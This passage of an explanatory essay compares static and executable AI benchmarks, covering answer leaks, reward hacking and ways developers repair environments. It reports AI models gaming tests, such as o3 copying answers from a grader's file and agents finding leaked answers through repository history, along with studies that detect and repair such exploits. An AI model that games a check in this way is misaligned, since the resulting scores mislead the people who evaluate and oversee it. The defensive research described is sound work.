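On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of hackable tasks to under 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. As with Xiaomi's hack agent, zero means only that this attacker found no more hacks. The repaired graders must also still accept correct work.

### What developers can repair

Once the answers to a static test are public, nobody can remove them from every website and training set. The same is true of a published bug fix, but an executable test gives the developer other ways to recover. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaks through repository history or web search in the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used. Poolside removed the history, ran its models again on the cleaned images and reported only those scores. A judge model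 and human reviewers also checked the runs for hacking and found no significant amount. Rerunning a static test with leaked answers would help only if the questions were new or the model had not learned the old answers.

Small changes to an environment can greatly reduce cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat. On one task, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. When Thaman removed that file from the environment, o3 solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, such changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. They did not reduce the share of tasks the models solved.

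Developers can repair environments during training. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that checks passing attempts for signs of an exploit and sends suspicious environments to a repair agent. The task description stays the same, and the attempt that revealed the fault is not penalized. In 20 controlled training runs, the best version reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% and raised the share of held-out tasks solved at least once in eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%. The procedure also did better than penalizing or ignoring attempts flagged by the same detector. One likely reason is that repair removes the shortcut and lets the model keep practising on a hard task, whereas a penalty leaves the shortcut in place for any attempt the detector misses.

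Developers can also change a test's inputs so that memorized results fail, as Zeng and colleagues did with their blockchain tests. They can do the same with some static questions, for example by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but a question about a historical fact has only one answer.

Keeping tests on a private server protects both static and executable tests. A static test leaks almost nothing except its score if the answers are private and the agent has no tools, so it is the safer choice when a short answer is enough to show the skill. An executable test still has to run the agent's code, so the server must isolate that code from the tests and the scoring program.

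Executable tests are therefore worse at keeping answers secret during a run and at protecting the grader from the agent. They also need new checks whenever a more capable agent uses them. Static tests are no better at preventing overfitting through repeated scores, because rewards can train a model to fit an answer key just as they can train it to fit executable tests. Developers can recover from a leak more easily with executable tests, because they can close the route, change the inputs and measure how much the score falls. This only helps if they keep the environment and the trajectories and pay for the rerun. A leaking executable test that nobody reruns is worse than a static one, because its score may include both memorized answers and answers the agent found during the run.
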